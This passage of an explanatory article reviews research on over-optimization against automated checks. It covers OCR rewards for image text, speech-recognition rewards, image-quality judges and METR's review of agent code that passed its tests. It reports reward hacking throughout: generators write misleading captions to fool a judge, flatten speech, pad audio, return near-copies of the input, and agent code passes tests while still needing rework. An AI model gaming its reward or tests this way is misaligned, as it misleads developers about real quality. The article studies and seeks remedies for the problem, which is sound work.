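where C is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log C, further optimization brings no further benefit unless the developers also collect more data. The best gains on 128 new prompts fitted the predicted √log C well, explaining 95–99% of the variation, although for the smallest reward models log C fitted about equally well. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log C by only 40%.

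Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, measured how the average human rating of summaries, translations and stories changed when they gave more weight to items that scored well on a machine check or with one of the raters. In the notation above, the gain was close to Ad + Bd², which is the best-of-n curve with B in place of −β. A depends on the overall correlation between scores and ratings, while B depends on how good the items with unusual scores are. Two checks with the same correlation can therefore lead to different curves.

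The test covers only very gentle optimization, up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and even best-of-2 usually exceeds that. So the human ratings support the curve's shape only near its start. The evidence for a later fall comes from studies that used a model in place of human raters.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three alternatives to quality rising and then falling: it can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

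### When to expect a small gap

A light search usually keeps the gap small. In the texture example, picking from 10 signs instead of 1,000 avoided nearly all the damage. How light the search must be depends on the check. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were noisy, about the level of disagreement among real annotators. In that experiment, quality began to fall beyond 16 samples.

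The gap is also likely to be small if the generator can't influence what causes the errors. For example, an OCR program might grade photographs of printed signs and make errors only because of random camera noise. The generator can't learn to produce noise that raises its score, so training on many photographs averages the noise out. Best-of-n would still favor signs whose scores were raised by noise, but a second photograph of the winner would give an unbiased score. Errors caused by the shapes of the letters are more dangerous because the generator can learn to produce shapes that the program overrates.

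Finally, the check has to cover what people look at. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator using only CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while two scores meant to predict human preferences fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. CLIP had correctly predicted which images people preferred only 60% of the time, compared with 73% and 88% for the other two.

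A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of examples can still be worse to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some automated judges to reason before comparing short stories and others to answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, a larger model rated the writer trained with the immediate judge higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. One writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501.

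The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The larger model is an imperfect reference too. It agreed with the ranking from Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, and nobody checked whether it agreed with people on the stories the trained models wrote.

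## What happens when output is rewarded for being machine-readable?

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs were images that people could read but programs could not. Developers of image generators want text that both can read, and because OCR takes little compute, they use it to train generators to draw signs, posters and menus. This training greatly improves spelling. Its effect on the text's appearance is less clear because most studies score the results with another program.

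### Training a generator to write

A common training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The generator draws several images for the same prompt, and an OCR program reads each one. As before, the reward is S = 1 − N_e/N_t, for N_e character errors in a text of N_t characters. The software then calculates how far each image's reward lies above or below the group's average:

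A_i = (S_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes images with a positive *advantage* (A_i) more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows an invented group of four signs for a bakery.

| Sign | OCR transcript | N_e | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-made letters | BAKERY | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Malformed K, E and R | BAKERY | 0 | 1 | +1 |
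| Malformed K | BAXERY | 1 | 0.83 | −1 |
| Well-made letters, one missing | BAKRY | 1 | 0.83 | −1 |

In the second sign, the OCR program corrects three bad letters, so training encourages this sign as strongly as the flawless one. The third sign has only one bad letter, but training discourages it because the program misreads that letter. An OCR reward therefore penalizes malformed letters only when they change the transcript.

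The reward also stops helping once the generator spells reliably. If the program reads all four signs as "BAKERY", every advantage is zero, and training does not favor the well-made letters. Text that the program skips doesn't affect the reward either, so a line of blurred scribble under the word would go unpenalized if it never appeared in the transcript.

### How often do models notice malformed letters?

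Zhu and colleagues measured how well OCR programs and vision-language models detect malformed characters in generated images. They told the vision-language models to transcribe the text and replace each malformed character with a special marker. A model's answer counted as a match if it had between 70% and 143% as many markers as human annotators had used. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of a model's detections that were right) with recall (the share of true cases it found).

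| Model | English images | Chinese images |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5, a standard OCR program | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| TextPecker, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| TextPecker, based on InternVL3-8B | 0.870 | 0.927 |

The OCR program's score is unsurprising, since its developers built it to transcribe text, not to mark bad letters. The vision-language models had explicit instructions and still did badly. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

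The last two rows show that the problem lies mainly in what the models had learned to do. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on about 690,000 human-annotated samples and about 730,000 synthetic ones. For many of the synthetic samples, a program deleted, swapped or added strokes in Chinese characters. Both models then noticed most of the defects. Ordinary training in text recognition, like training on CAPTCHAs, rewards a model for recovering the word despite the damage.

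The scores near 0.87 probably overstate how well the trained models would do on other images, because the training and test images came from the same collection. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a generator not among the training sources, the F1 score was 0.752, and on its most heavily stylized lettering it was 0.571. The test also compares only the number of malformed characters, so a model could pass by marking the wrong ones.

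### Does an OCR reward leave letters malformed?

Zhu and colleagues then used TextPecker as a reward for training image generators. Half of the reward measures spelling, with each marked character counting against the word it belongs to. The other half measures the shapes of the characters:

S_Q = 1 − 5 · N_a/N_P, with a minimum of 0

N_P is the number of characters in the image, and N_a is the number that TextPecker marks as malformed. Because of the factor of 5, even a few malformed letters lower the score sharply. If TextPecker marks the K, E and R on the second bakery sign, the shape score is 0. The spelling score is 0.5 if each marker counts as one wrong letter, so the total is 0.25, compared with 1 from OCR.

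To evaluate the generators, the researchers dropped the factor of 5, so the shape score became the share of characters that TextPecker did not mark. The table gives these scores for their own test prompts.

| Generator | Before training | After OCR reward | After TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.671 | 0.940 | 0.959 |
| Flux.1 dev | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
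| Qwen-Image, Chinese text | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.973 |

The plain OCR reward greatly improved letter shapes. For Flux, the share of characters marked as malformed fell from about 33% to 2.4%, and the TextPecker reward lowered it only a little further, to 1.2%. This is evidence against the idea that generators trained on OCR learn to spell while drawing letters as badly as before. Perhaps many of the original defects were serious enough to cause misreadings, as with the third bakery sign. A generator that learns to spell a word correctly may also tend to draw it more cleanly.

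The two improvements are not equally well supported. TextPecker was not used to train the OCR-rewarded generators, so it is a held-out check for them. For the generators in the last column, TextPecker supplied both the reward and the final score, so their small advantage could come partly from letters that it scores too highly.

Zhu and colleagues ran two partial checks on this. First, they rescored Stable Diffusion with the InternVL3 version of TextPecker, which gave the OCR-trained generator 0.907 and the TextPecker-trained one 0.959. But both versions of TextPecker were trained on the same annotations, so they may miss the same errors. Second, they used the text readers from three existing benchmarks. The TextPecker-trained generators beat the OCR-trained ones in 9 of 11 comparisons, but these readers measure spelling and can't detect a badly drawn letter that they still recognize.

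In one comparison, on the CVTG-2K benchmark, two machine checks disagreed about which training made Stable Diffusion spell better. The benchmark's own reader gave it a higher spelling score after TextPecker training than after OCR training (0.596 against 0.513), while TextPecker gave it a lower one (0.593 against 0.671). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to OCR being too generous to malformed text, but that explanation doesn't fit well, because TextPecker gave the two trained versions almost identical shape scores. The study includes no human ratings of their output, which could have settled the matter.

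### Other rewards for well-made letters

In *TextAlign*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a reward based on eight yes-or-no judgements by a vision-language model. Two are about whether the image as a whole has no readable text and whether any letters are badly misshapen. Three are about missing, extra or replaced words, and three are about missing, extra or replaced letters. The reward is the share of the eight judgements in which the model finds no defect.

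The malformed bakery sign would lose an eighth of its reward only if the model detected the misshapen letters. The TextPecker test suggests that models without special training often wouldn't detect them, although Cui and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, which is newer than the models in the table above.

They evaluated the results with a separate OCR program. The share of images with exactly the right words rose from 16.7% to 20.4% for Flux, and from 52.8% to 56.5% for a stronger generator, Z-Image-Turbo. In a user study, the trained versions also received more votes than the originals, both for accurate text and for how well the text fitted into the picture. The votes are better evidence about appearance than the OCR scores, which can't show whether the judgement about misshapen letters changed their shapes.

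Another approach keeps the OCR program but uses more of its output. *TextRefine* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that edits the text on product posters. When the task was to replace one Chinese character, the reward was the highest probability the OCR program gave the requested character at any point in its reading. Two characters that the program reads correctly can then get different rewards, because a missing stroke may lower the program's confidence without changing its answer.

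The success rate on 200 rare characters was 76.0% with this reward and 73.0% with one that only distinguished right from wrong. The difference is six characters, and the researchers measured success with the same OCR program that supplied the reward. A recognizer's confidence is also an unreliable guide to how well a character is drawn, as Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images of digits showed.

### Equal OCR accuracy and different human verdicts

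An OCR reward also scores only the text in the picture. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training only on text rewards makes the pictures less attractive, and in later experiments they added two scores for general image quality.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, tested the effect with human raters. They compared two ways of training Stable Diffusion 3. One version received only the OCR reward. The other received a combined reward:

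λ · OCR reward + (1 − λ) · similarity to a reference image

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Qwen-Image, a different generator, produced eight reference images for each prompt, and the model CLIP measured how similar the new image was to a reference.

OCR accuracy rose from 0.58 before training to 0.91 after it for both versions, so this score alone gives no reason to choose between them. But experts comparing pairs of images preferred the aesthetics of the version trained with reference images 85.3% of the time.

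The experts also judged the OCR-only version worse than the original Stable Diffusion 3 in both aesthetics and image quality, even though its reward had risen by more than half. For a developer who wants attractive posters with correct text, this is a clear example of reward hacking.

Mao and colleagues report in the main text that their human study collected 12,000 judgements, which is what 12 experts would produce by each comparing 100 pairs of images in each of 10 match-ups. But they write in an appendix that three experts judged each pair, which would give 300 judgements per 100 pairs. Chance can't plausibly explain an 85.3% preference with either number.

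The experts judged the whole image and weren't asked whether individual letters were well made, so the result doesn't show that OCR accepted malformed text. Both versions may have drawn equally good letters and differed in composition, colors or background. This is mainly a case of people noticing something that the check doesn't measure.

The reference images limited the damage and also added information, since they came from a generator that was better at drawing text. But they do not explain the OCR accuracy. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion to imitate them directly, without reinforcement learning, its OCR accuracy reached only 0.68.

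Training with reference images was also an incomplete remedy. The experts preferred the resulting model to the original Stable Diffusion 3 by 77.6% for following the prompt, but found its images slightly less attractive. A KL penalty was less successful. It held OCR accuracy to 0.80, and Mao and colleagues report that the images still looked worse than those from the model trained with references.

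### The same experiment with a preference score

Mao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PickScore, a reward model trained to predict which of two images people will prefer. Such models respond to much more of the picture than OCR does, but they have their own biases, such as giving higher scores to oversaturated colors.

The researchers had noticed that PickScore gave low scores to many good reference images, so they treated it as a warning sign when the generator's images scored higher on average than the references. Whenever this happened, they retrained the reward model to score the references higher and the generated images lower, then continued training the generator. This reward is called *adversarial* because the reward model learns to tell generated images from references while the generator learns to make that difficult.

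| Version of Stable Diffusion 3 | OCR accuracy when trained on OCR | PickScore when trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 21.70 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.91 | 22.82 |
| With reference images | 0.91 | 22.78 |
| Ordinary reward and KL penalty | 0.80 | 21.84 |

The second and third rows are again almost the same, but experts preferred the version with the adversarial reward 70% of the time. This figure is for image quality in the results section but for aesthetics in the introduction. Either way, a score based on human preferences also did not reflect a difference that people could see after training. The adversarial version improved on the original in aesthetics but lost some image quality.

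In a third experiment, the researchers replaced OCR and PickScore in the reward with DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and a small added network that learned to tell reference images from generated ones. The generator's OCR accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and experts preferred its images to the original model's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time. Making generated images look more like reference images can therefore also improve their text, though accuracy rose much less than with a direct OCR reward.

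### Speech that a recognizer can transcribe

Developers train speech generators in a similar way. A speech-recognition program transcribes the generated audio, and the reward depends on how closely the transcript matches the intended text. The transcript omits the rise and fall of the voice, just as an OCR transcript omits the shapes of the letters' strokes.

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean speech generator for call centers with this kind of reward. *Prosody* means the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech. The reward combined two measures from the recognizer: c, the share of characters it got wrong, and ℓ, which is lower when the recognizer gives the intended text a higher probability. The formulas convert each to a score between 0 and 1:

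U_c = 1 − tanh(τ_c · c)

U_ℓ = exp(−ℓ/τ_ℓ)

R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ)

The two τ values set how sensitive the scores are. R is a weighted harmonic mean, so a poor result on either measure lowers the reward sharply. Neither measure includes pitch.

In blind comparisons, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two recordings sounded more natural in pitch and flow. Shin and colleagues converted the votes to Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

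| Version of the speech generator | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.9% | 1150 |
| Rewarded for accurate transcription | 2.2% | 754 |
| Also rewarded for matching the speaker's voice | 42.6% | 879 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

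The transcription reward produced the lowest error rate and the lowest listener rating of any system in the study, including three commercial ones. The original version was rated 396 points higher, so by the usual Elo formula listeners would prefer it about 91% of the time. Measured pitch varied much less after training, and Shin and colleagues describe the speech as nearly monotone. It is unclear why a reward that ignores pitch would flatten it. The recognizer may transcribe evenly spoken words with higher confidence, in which case the reward would indirectly favor a flat voice.

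Adding a reward for similarity to the original speaker raised the similarity score but didn't fix the problem. The generator often failed to stop at the end of a sentence, which helps explain the very high error rate.

The researchers then trained on human preferences, with 200 new pairs of recordings in each round. This avoided the collapse, but only the second round produced a generator rated higher than the original. The difference was 40 points, which predicts that listeners would choose the newer version about 56% of the time. With 596 votes divided among nine systems, an advantage this small could be due to chance.

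In another study, almost the same reward made speech sound more natural to listeners. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same combination of error rate and recognizer confidence to train the speech generator CosyVoice2. Ten native speakers each of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean rated its naturalness on a five-point scale. The average rating for English rose from 4.22 to 4.43, and the ratings for the other three languages also improved significantly.

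Several differences could explain the opposite results. Liu, Hu and colleagues trained on only 4,000 sentences and used a KL penalty, while Shin and colleagues used 1.6 million text prompts. As the previous section showed, lighter optimization usually does less damage. The generators also differed. In CosyVoice2, a language model produces units of speech that correspond closely to the text, and a separate component adds acoustic detail. The Korean generator was based on Llasa-1B, whose language model also controls the acoustic detail and so may be able to change the voice more. When Liu, Hu and colleagues trained Llasa-1B, its error rate on English fell from 4.95% to 2.17%, but listeners heard no significant improvement in naturalness.

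The recognizer's transcript may also be more useful as part of a reward than as the whole reward. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained a speech generator on SCOREQ, which predicts how people will rate a recording's quality. The SCOREQ reward rose almost to its maximum, but the recordings filled with padding, and their Elo rating from 30 listeners fell from 2098 to 1675. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the padding.

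A reward that gave equal weight to the recognizer's word error rate and two other predictors of quality avoided this. The resulting model's Elo rating was 2125, statistically indistinguishable from the original 2098. Asonitis and colleagues included the word error rate because padded or cut-off speech would produce transcription errors. They did not test the same mixture without it, and one of the two other predictors had done no harm when used alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the word error rate helped.

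## What happens when images are rewarded by automated judges of quality?

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward was higher when the description was closer in meaning to the prompt. The generator began to write the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Writing like this misled LLaVA about the number of animals, but a person would see the wrong number of turtles under a misspelled caption.

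The same kind of reward worked much better for prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes. After training, the images matched these prompts far more closely, even for "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator had never drawn successfully. The improvement carried over to animals and activities that were not in the training prompts. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, though the reward did not explicitly favor that style. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes were mostly cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

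### Three kinds of judge

Most automated judges of images predict what people prefer, look for the objects in the prompt, or answer questions about the picture.

Judges of the first kind are reward models trained on human choices between two images. The model gives each image a score r, and a common formula, called Bradley–Terry, turns the scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

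When two images have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The score therefore combines everything that influenced those choices, including color, composition and how well the image matched the prompt. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on four sets of human choices. Average accuracy ranged from 62% for LRM-SD1.5 to 75% for HPSv3, compared with 50% for guessing.

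An object detector, such as Grounding DINO, searches the image for the objects named in the prompt. The reward depends on whether it finds them, and sometimes on their number or position. The reward doesn't directly measure beauty, so a badly distorted chair can receive the full reward if the detector still recognizes it as a chair.

A vision-language model can answer more specific questions, such as whether the cat is to the left of the sofa. The score is usually the probability the model gives to "yes", or the share of a checklist it answers with "yes". However, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoRubric-T2I* that such judges, without training on human choices, could be up to 10% worse than reward models at predicting which image people prefer.

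The three kinds differ in their task but may use similar software. HPSv3, for example, is built on a vision-language model but trained to predict preferences.

### One generator and four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges affect the same generator, Janus-Pro. They trained it separately with four rewards: the preference model HPS, the detector Grounding DINO, the two together, and ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Over about 3,000 training steps, they tracked eight automatic scores: four for beauty or image quality, three for the match with the prompt, and one for both.

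Training on each reward mainly raised scores similar to that reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but lowered the scores for drawing the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM had the opposite effect. Three of the eight scores did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward produced steadier but more moderate gains. In the HPS run, the scores collapsed soon after step 1,200.

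Training with HPS as a reward led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colors, even when Grounding DINO was added. When Grounding DINO or ORM was the only reward, the generator drew simpler scenes centered on the requested objects, where the objects are presumably easier to detect.

All four versions also drew malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. It is less clear that the training caused these defects. Hong and colleagues later built a judge to detect them, and its scores did not rise meaningfully during training with any of the four rewards. The rewards therefore failed to remove the defects, but they may not have caused them.

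### Do the judges notice malformed objects?

To test this directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, with both images in each pair made from the same prompt. People had marked one image in each pair as sound and the other as visibly defective. An automated judge got one point for scoring the sound image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Judge | What it scores | Sound image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
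|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | Beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | Match with prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | Requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
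| ArtifactReward | Visible defects | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

A judge with an accuracy below 0.5 tends to reward the defect. If a generator produces a defect-free image and a defective one for the same prompt, MANIQA scores the defective one higher about 60% of the time. Training then favors the defective image more often than the defect-free one. However, the table counts only which image scored higher, so a few large differences in favor of defect-free images could outweigh many small ones against them. The two images may also differ in color or composition, so MANIQA may not be responding to the defect itself.

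Judges with accuracies near 0.5 can fail in different ways. HPS always scored one image higher, but its choices were barely better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and in the other 59 it scored the sound image higher 46 times. These defects therefore have little direct effect on Grounding DINO's reward. They can still become more common if they tend to accompany something the judge does reward, such as an object that is easy to detect.

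None of the judges that Hong and colleagues used for training scored below 0.5, so judges that barely responded to defects are a better explanation for the malformed objects in their experiments than judges that favored defects.

### Adding a judge for defects

The last judge in the table, ArtifactReward, is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted with a question about image artifacts. Hong and colleagues started with a question about whether the image contained any unrealistic artifacts. A program tested the question on about 200 labeled images, used a language model to examine the mistakes and suggest new wordings, and kept the wordings that worked best. The final question includes instructions to look for problems such as blending errors and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

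Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the images used to choose the question. If the two sets overlap, 0.80 is probably too high an estimate for new images.

They then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The next table shows how GPT-4o scored the realism of images that the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro generated from WISE, a set of test prompts.

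| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, but the original four rewards also raised it in six of eight cases, including all four for the smaller generator. Only HPS and Grounding DINO, each used alone on the larger generator, made the images less realistic by this measure, possibly because its images were more realistic to begin with. Describing all four rewards as reward hacking fits these results poorly if the term means an overall loss of quality, but better under the broader definition, which includes neglect of a quality that nobody measured.

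People did not rate the final images. Besides GPT-4o, Hong and colleagues used two benchmarks that also relied on models. These models were held out of the training, but they might miss the same defects as ArtifactReward. The only human evidence is the labels on the images used to build and test the judge.

### People nobody asked for

Other studies from 2026 report similar changes. Kao and colleagues trained a generator with HPSv3 as the reward and asked it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps, it added a person to the picture, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

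Liu and colleagues saw the same thing with a judge they trained on human choices released with HPSv3. Late in a long training run, their generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and the judge tended to score images with people higher. The two cases may have a common source in the HPSv3 data. If the preferred images in those data often showed people, a reward model could learn to score images higher just for containing them.

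Changes in style depend more on the judge. Liu and colleagues' generator drifted toward anime when the prompt didn't ask for realism. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, where images became too photographic even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. They also found that some reward models encouraged garbled text that nobody had requested. A viewer would notice the malformed letters, as with the caption above the turtles.

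Ba and colleagues had experts label the damage caused by four judges. CLIP led to blurred detail and blocky textures, and HPS led to over-saturated colors and vertical stripes. HP, a preference model, produced odd edges and harsh color transitions. ICT, which like CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, did the mildest damage, making images too smooth and flat. Each judge's pattern stayed much the same when the training method changed, which suggests that the patterns come from the judges' errors. If so, a different judge might detect them.

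### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy for over-optimization depends on an assumption, and researchers have measured drawbacks for most of them. The two results from Mao and colleagues come from the experiments on OCR and preference rewards described in the previous section.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several judges together | No bad image gets a high total score | A sum of four scores raised all four in 12.7% of images, against 13.7% for training on HP alone (Ba and colleagues) |
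| A judge for defects | Developers know which defects to look for | With HPS, the smaller generator's aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55 (Hong and colleagues) |
| KL penalty | Good images are close to what the original generator draws | OCR accuracy reached 0.80 instead of 0.91 (Mao and colleagues) |
| Early stopping | Someone can tell when quality starts to fall | Any improvement that longer training would have brought |
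| Retraining the judge during optimization | Developers have better images to compare with | Some image quality, compared with the original generator (Mao and colleagues) |

**Several judges.** Adding scores together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. *Trust Your Critic* (2026) gives an example from image editing, in which a model must follow an instruction but leave the rest of the picture alone. The reward was half for consistency with the original picture and half for carrying out the edit. The model learned to return pictures that looked almost the same as the original. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an exact copy gets 1 for consistency and 0 for the edit, for a total of 0.5. Changing the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 helped only partly, so the researchers multiplied the scores instead:

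R = edit × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

An exact copy now gets 0, while a picture that scores 0.8 on both gets about 0.74.

Training a generator on the sum of several judges' scores can also mainly improve whichever score is easiest to raise. When Ba and colleagues gave four judges equal weight, the trained generator beat the original on HPS for 83% of prompts, but on the other three for only 47–52%. They also argue that the score a good image can reach varies by prompt, so training toward the same target for every prompt makes some images worse. They instead set a separate target for each prompt. The original generator makes 50 images, and the software keeps those that no other image matches or beats on every score. The generator is then trained toward the scores of these images. This method assumes that the original generator's best images are good enough to imitate.

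Liu and colleagues report that a KL penalty and limits on the size of each training update delayed the unwanted people and the drift toward anime. They do not say how much these measures lowered reward or quality. Black and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and scored higher than DPOK, a similar method that used one, on both the training reward, ImageReward, and an aesthetic score not used in training. But they took DPOK's results from the DPOK paper, and the two methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

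**Early stopping.** Black and colleagues picked the last saved version of their generator from before the images began to deteriorate. A held-out score can make this easier. In Liu and colleagues' long runs, PickScore, a preference model not used in training, rose with the reward at first and later stalled or fell. But one stopping point may not suit every prompt. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on four prompts, they saw clear over-optimization on only one, "four wolves in the park", by the end of the run.

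The damage may barely show in the training scores. In one of Ba and colleagues' runs, experts saw damage from HPS beginning at step 200, but neither the average scores nor their spread changed clearly then. The researchers instead had GPT-4o examine images every 100 steps and compare them with examples of each judge's typical damage. If GPT-4o found a match, the software dropped the judge responsible and returned to an earlier version of the generator. The software dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. GPT-4o agreed with experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, though it could miss kinds of damage not among the examples.

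**Retraining the judge.** Mao and colleagues' adversarial reward retrains the judge, and experts usually preferred its results to those of ordinary training. One round of retraining may not be enough, since Nguyen and colleagues could still fool their digit classifier after many rounds. Zhang and colleagues left the judge unchanged and instead retrained a small network that helps estimate rewards for half-finished images, periodically resetting its most active parts. They report that the generator's gains carried over better to other automatic judges that were not used in training.

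### When human ratings also rose

Ban and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that training on automated judges can produce images people prefer. They report that when they trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on a single preference model, the reward kept rising while quality soon leveled off and then fell. They then combined a preference model with two checklists answered by a vision-language model, the first covering whether the image contained what the prompt requested and the second whether it contained anything unwanted. The second checklist counted only for prompts that left little room for invention.

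They also used vetoes for known exploits, such as garbled text. Let z be an image's preference score relative to other images, so that 0 is average. If a detector finds an exploit that matters for the prompt, the software replaces z with:

min(z, 0)

An overly photographic image for a cartoon prompt therefore loses any bonus for being attractive. An image without the exploit keeps its score but gets nothing extra for passing the detector, because such a reward could train the generator to fool the detector as well. Vetoes work only for exploits the developers have already seen.

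Users of Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which model made them, then voted on the results. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1133 to 1202, which means people would choose the trained version over the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, rose from 1204 to 1224, which means people would choose its trained version about 53% of the time. Arena's researchers had trained the preference model on about 5 million earlier votes from the same site, so people whose tastes differ from those of Arena's users might see less improvement.

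Ba and colleagues also had ten annotators compare images for 300 prompts. The annotators preferred the generator trained with the paper's method to the original 76% of the time, even though its images scored lower on CLIP for more than half the prompts in a separate test. They preferred it to a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four judges 80% of the time, but to one trained on HP alone only 61% of the time. HP was the best of the four at predicting human choices, so choosing one good judge may have mattered more than combining several.

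## Does the gap appear in prose and code?

An automated judge of images has to identify what a picture shows before grading it. With code and prose, the person and the machine check can start from the same characters, so a misread letter rarely causes a disagreement.

Developers usually check code with tests, which run the program and compare its results with known answers. Most prose has no known answer, so they score it with a trained grader or a language model.

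### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review of the same code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, which the human developers had written for their own solutions.

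The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. They judged that all 15 attempts, including four that passed every test, needed substantial extra work before the project could accept them.

| Problem | Share of the 4 that passed | Share of the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
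| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the first row, the problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR estimated that the four passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

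Four is a very small sample, though. Even if a project would accept half of all passing attempts, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that it rejected all four. The reviewers also didn't run the projects themselves.

One of the tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji made of several characters. The human developer's function counts the visible characters, then steps through the string and copies the ones requested. The agent's function uses a helper function to list every possible cutting point, then cuts the string at the right ones. It also checks the type of each argument, which the human version does not do. Both return "hel" when asked for the first three characters of "hello", so a test that compares results like this can't distinguish them, but someone maintaining the code might object to the helper function or the type checks.

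### Would the maintainers accept it?

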